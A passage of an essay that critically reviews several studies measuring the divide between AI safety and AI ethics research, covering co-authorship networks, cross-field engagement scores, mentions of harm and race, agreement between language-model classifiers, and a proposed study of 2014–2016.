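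Part of this difference results from the method, because authors are labelled by their papers and co-authors share papers. Two people who wrote all their papers together must get the same label. An author with only safety matches cannot have written with one who has only ethics matches, because their joint paper would have counted toward both authors' scores. The 17 links between the two fields must therefore involve authors with matches in both. Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned these authors to one side, although they describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field.

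They compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling breaks the connection between shared papers and shared labels, so the comparison cannot correct for it. A better test would label each author in a pair using only the papers she wrote without the other. The preference would probably remain, since 83 is far above 51, but nobody knows how large it would be.

### Removing the bridging authors

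Some authors connect the two fields by writing with people in both. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 authors with the most co-authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8%. Removing the top 400 raised it to 90.7%. The best-connected authors therefore account for a disproportionate share of the links between the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. They state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and they kept that sentence in the conference proceedings version (Roytburg and Miller 2026). However, their detailed results are for the top 5% of authors, not papers. These results include two comparisons, one with shuffled labels and one in which each author keeps the same number of links but to random people.

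| Authors removed | Paths through the top 5%, actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the labels are shuffled, "safety" and "ethics" are arbitrary groups, yet 86.4% of the paths between them still run through the top 5% of authors. The high share in the real network is therefore mostly a result of a few people having very many co-authors, and is weak evidence about the divide. Roytburg and Miller also write that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the comparisons. But the share for the top 5% falls least in the real network, by 37 points, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

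The distances between authors are better evidence of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when field labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs can, so ethics researchers are less connected to one another than to safety researchers. By seven steps, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

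*What holds AI safety together?*, a post by social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship only within AI safety. The students chose 200 papers from 2015–2025 by hand, starting with landmark papers and checking their selection against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors, over 95% of whom belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but this group made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by how often they lie on the paths between other authors.

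The students wanted to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, and asked readers what was missing. One reader replied that a single fellowship programme had contributed to about 185 papers. Another pointed out that the rule for selecting papers affects the conclusions and should be stated explicitly. The data include no ethics papers for comparison, so they cannot show how far safety research is from ethics research.

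### References to the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers for signs that researchers who never write together still read each other's work. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers published at the two main ethics conferences, FAccT (the later name of FAT\*) and AIES, from the start of both in 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection of their own, for a total of 1,780 papers up to July 2025.

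A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and *integration* how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high and sorted the papers into four groups:

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 95.4% of all papers |
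| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |

They also found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Ethics papers were more likely to reject the other field's framing outright (1.5% against 0.3%), and safety papers were more likely to combine the two sets of concerns.

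"Disengagement" is a misleading name for the largest group, which contains 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets a low score simply for containing little about the other field. A paper on noisy training labels gets one even if its authors have never heard of the dispute. The scores therefore don't show why these papers say so little about the other field. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably belong to this group too, because it gives fairness one line in a section on related work, and a passing mention of the other field scores 2 for engagement.

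The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first placed in the three small groups. Their scores initially showed modest agreement with the model's. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if they were persuaded. Agreement was then substantial, but this final figure overstates how well independent human scores match the model's.

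About 31% of the 91 papers in the bridging and confrontation groups deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 91 deals with robustness to attack, a topic of 20% of disengaged papers. Researchers in the two fields therefore engage with each other mainly over whose values a system should follow, the question that Skirpan and Gorelick raised in 2017, and rarely over engineering.

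Yet the two fields work separately on some of the same engineering problems. On distributional shift, safety researchers study whether a model's performance gets worse when the data change, and ethics researchers study whether its fairness does.

### Harm to people in safety papers

Silva and Oduro asked what each field writes about. They collected 69,344 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract. A language model then classified the other 69,290 by title and abstract in two stages. It first assigned each paper to ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, keeping doubtful cases as ethics or safety. A second, more detailed pass removed papers that raised ethics or safety only in passing, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

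The abstracts of 246 safety papers (11.3%) and 3,286 ethics papers (77.8%) mentioned some harm from AI to people or social groups. The safety share rose only slightly as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. It ranged by topic from 2% for interpretability, which studies how models work internally, to 46% for auditing.

Some of this contrast also follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define AI ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so an ethics paper will usually mention such a harm. They also told the model not to count "harmful content" or catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. An abstract that warned of human extinction and named no other harm would therefore count as mentioning no harm to people. The 11.3% measures only how often safety papers mention the kinds of harm that ethics researchers study, not whether safety researchers care about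 people.

The safety papers contain little about catastrophe. Of these papers, 72% deal with interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, or training methods for alignment. Only 28, or 1.3%, deal with controlling untrustworthy systems, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. These conference papers therefore offer little support for the criticism that safety researchers neglect present harms because they focus on catastrophe, though work on catastrophe may appear elsewhere.

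*AI Safety for Everyone* reaches a similar result with a different method. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added works connected to eleven influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the article by Russell and colleagues. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383 and sorted these by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The papers on existential risk fell in the smallest group, which dealt with undesirable behaviour by agents.

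Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. Their search makes that conclusion easier to reach, because searching for "robust" returns many papers on robustness. It is also poorly suited to finding work on discrimination. The search terms include neither "fair" nor "bias", and the screening removed papers whose contribution was specific to one field of application, which would exclude a study of risk scores in criminal courts. They mention "potential biases" among the concerns of AI safety research, but none of their eight types of risk is about discrimination.

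### Measures that do not depend on the label

Silva and Oduro faced a similar difficulty with race. Their rules send a paper on social bias in language models to ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They acknowledge that the finding "race research is classified as ethics" is therefore partly true by construction. They offer three other measures, which they describe as independent of the label:

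- *Mentions of race in safety papers.* Six of the eight that mention race treat it only as an attribute in a dataset.
- *Vocabulary.* For each of the 254 papers focused on race, the model recorded whether the abstract described the racial harm in the language of safety, ethics, both or neither. It found 245 in the language of ethics, six in neither, and three in the language of safety or both.
- *Place of publication.* The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 papers, though they account for only 2.5% of the corpus. The four machine learning conferences published 30.

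The count of mentions is less independent than the researchers suggest, because it covers only papers already labelled as safety, and the labelling rules had put most work on racial bias in other categories. If the model had labelled a paper on racist chatbot answers as safety, the count would have been nine.

The vocabulary measure is stronger because the model assessed an abstract's language separately from its class. Several of the 254 papers found that toxic-language filters, or training meant to make models harmless, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. The designers did not intend this harm, and it came from techniques meant to make the systems safer. It fits Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident well, but the abstracts describe it in the language of ethics.

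Place of publication is the measure that depends least on judgement. About 8% of papers at the ethics conferences focused on race, compared with 0.6% at the language processing conferences and 0.06% at the machine learning ones. Silva and Oduro looked for race only in papers classed as ethics or safety, so these rates miss some papers on race, but probably not enough to close the more than hundredfold gap between the ethics and machine learning conferences. However, the machine learning figure covers all papers at those conferences, most of which have nothing to do with safety.

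### How far the classifiers agreed

Since a language model did the sorting, Silva and Oduro had a model from another company repeat it on samples of 400 and 454 papers. They report agreement as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the two agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

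| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper as ethics or safety | 98% | 0.89 |
| Ethics or safety is more than a side note | 85% | 0.46 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |
| Paper focuses on race | 98% | 0.75 |
| Abstract names Black communities | almost 100% | 0.91 |

Two of the judgements have the same 85% agreement but very different kappas. Most papers that reached the second stage passed the "side note" test, so two careless classifiers would often agree by passing nearly everything. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to such lopsided data, is 0.79.

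One of the two researchers then reviewed all 131 judgements on which the models differed and sided with the main model in 96. But the researcher sided more often with the other model on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, always because the main model had kept an irrelevant one. This review cannot catch papers that both models got wrong, and because only one person did it, it does not show how often two people would have agreed.

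Two models can also classify papers identically under a definition that other researchers reject. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers in their own corpus with papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified. Silva and Oduro's model put 81% of Roytburg and Miller's 2,091 ethics papers in ethics, but only 27% of their 1,882 safety papers in safety. It put 31% of those safety papers in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics.

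The two teams studied largely the same conferences over the same six years and agreed on what ethics research was, but they disagreed about most of the safety papers because they defined safety differently. Roytburg and Miller's prompt defines it as making advanced systems "robust, reliable, and behave as intended". Silva and Oduro wanted the narrower sense that AI developers use in their own risk policies, so they moved robustness and uncertainty in narrow models to a separate class.

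### Where each study drew its boundary

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*, accepting anyone who identified as working on AI safety or ethics. They found that technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than other researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines less often. The team recruited mainly through a conference meant to unite the two fields, so people with no interest in the other field were probably underrepresented.

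*Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, an ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues (2023), described a community held together by shared beliefs about catastrophic risk, shared methods and overlapping funding. Silva and Oduro summarise this community as insular and developed mainly outside universities. The map of 200 papers instead puts universities at the centre of the network. Both can be right, since a community that began outside universities may have moved into them. The students also acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that fellows at non-profit programmes might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

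| Study | Period | What counts as safety | What counts as ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Safety keywords, then a model's judgement | Ethics keywords, then a model's judgement |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | Work on the dangers of highly capable systems | Work on harms to people and groups |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *Bridging the Gap* | to July 2025 | An earlier review, plus 35 laboratories and researchers | Everything at two conferences since 2018 |
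| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, *AI Safety for Everyone* | to November 2023 | Three search terms and a stated aim of safety | not studied |
| *What holds AI safety together?* | 2015–2025 | Works that practitioners treat as canon | not studied |
| Bo and colleagues | 2026 | People who say they work on safety or ethics | Same group |

The classification rules matter most for work near the border between safety and ethics. Silva and Oduro found 63 safety papers at the three ethics conferences. *Bridging the Gap* would count any of these that appeared at FAccT or AIES as ethics. Roytburg and Miller list "explainability" as a safety keyword and "transparency" as an ethics keyword, although researchers often use the two words for the same work. They also list "machine ethics" and "meaningful human control" as ethics terms. Heather Roff's 2015 grant for work on meaningful human control of weapons would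 therefore count as ethics, though the Future of Life Institute lists it under AI safety.

### Why these data do not describe 2014–2016

None of these studies reports links between the communities for 2014–2016. Roytburg and Miller say they left out the earlier work that shaped the two fields. The ethics conferences that *Bridging the Gap* relies on did not exist before 2018. The set of 200 papers begins in 2015, but the students did not analyse the early years separately. Bo and colleagues' respondents had worked in the field for four and a half years on average, so few of them were working in it during 2014–2016.

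Applying the recent results to 2014–2016 would also be risky because the field has changed so much. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025. About 85% of their safety papers date from 2024 or 2025, so their totals mostly reflect those two years. Agent foundations, the subject of MIRI's first agenda, made up 18% of safety papers in 2020 and less than 1% in 2025. Most of the researchers who now seldom cite fairness work did not write the agendas and are working on different problems.

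The communities may have been less separate in 2014–2016, when machine ethicists and MIRI staff presented at the same small workshop, or more separate, since fewer people worked in both. A study of those years could show which, and it would cover few enough papers for people to read them all in full.

1. *Choose works by origin, without regard to topic.* The researchers would collect everything from 2014–2016 by staff of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, everything that the 37 grants of 2015 produced, and every paper from the FAT/ML workshops and the AAAI workshops on ethics. They would analyse the employer, funder and venue lists separately, to see whether the result depends on the rule.
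2. *Code the topics by hand.* Two people would read each work without its author or venue and record every problem that it names or sets as research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, provides a model for this step: a plan, registered in advance, for two people to code a sample of at least 30 alignment papers.
3. *Record several kinds of link.* Co-authorship alone would find little among so few people. Citations, acknowledgements, shared grants and workshop programmes would reveal more. Russell and colleagues' thanks to Ryan Calo, for example, are a link that no co-authorship network contains.
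4. *Count only the citations that were possible.* Soares and Fallenstein could not have cited the fairness papers of 2016. The researchers would therefore compare each reference list with the works available when its authors wrote, and follow later citations until about 2018 to allow for the usual delay.
5. *Compare with other pairs of fields.* Most specialists cite their own field more than others, so a low rate of citation between safety and fairness means little by itself. Fairness and privacy would make a good comparison, since Dwork worked on both, and fairness and robotics would show how unrelated fields behave.

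Suppose, as an invented example, that fairness papers made up 4% of the works safety writers could have cited but only 1% of those they did cite, a quarter of the expected share. If computer security papers also received a quarter of their expected share, safety writers were no more cut off from fairness than from security. If security papers received their full share, the critics would have evidence of a gap specific to fairness. The real numbers might be too small to settle the question. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with six fairness papers among its 170 references, would dominate any total, so researchers would need to repeat the analysis without it.

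Even a clear result would measure only separation, since people can know about work they do not cite. To find out what the writers knew, researchers would have to interview them and look for drafts, reviewers' comments and correspondence. The rejected applications for the 2015 grants would be especially useful. Open Philanthropy could not publish them, but the Future of Life Institute might still be able to say how many of the nearly 300 proposals concerned discrimination.
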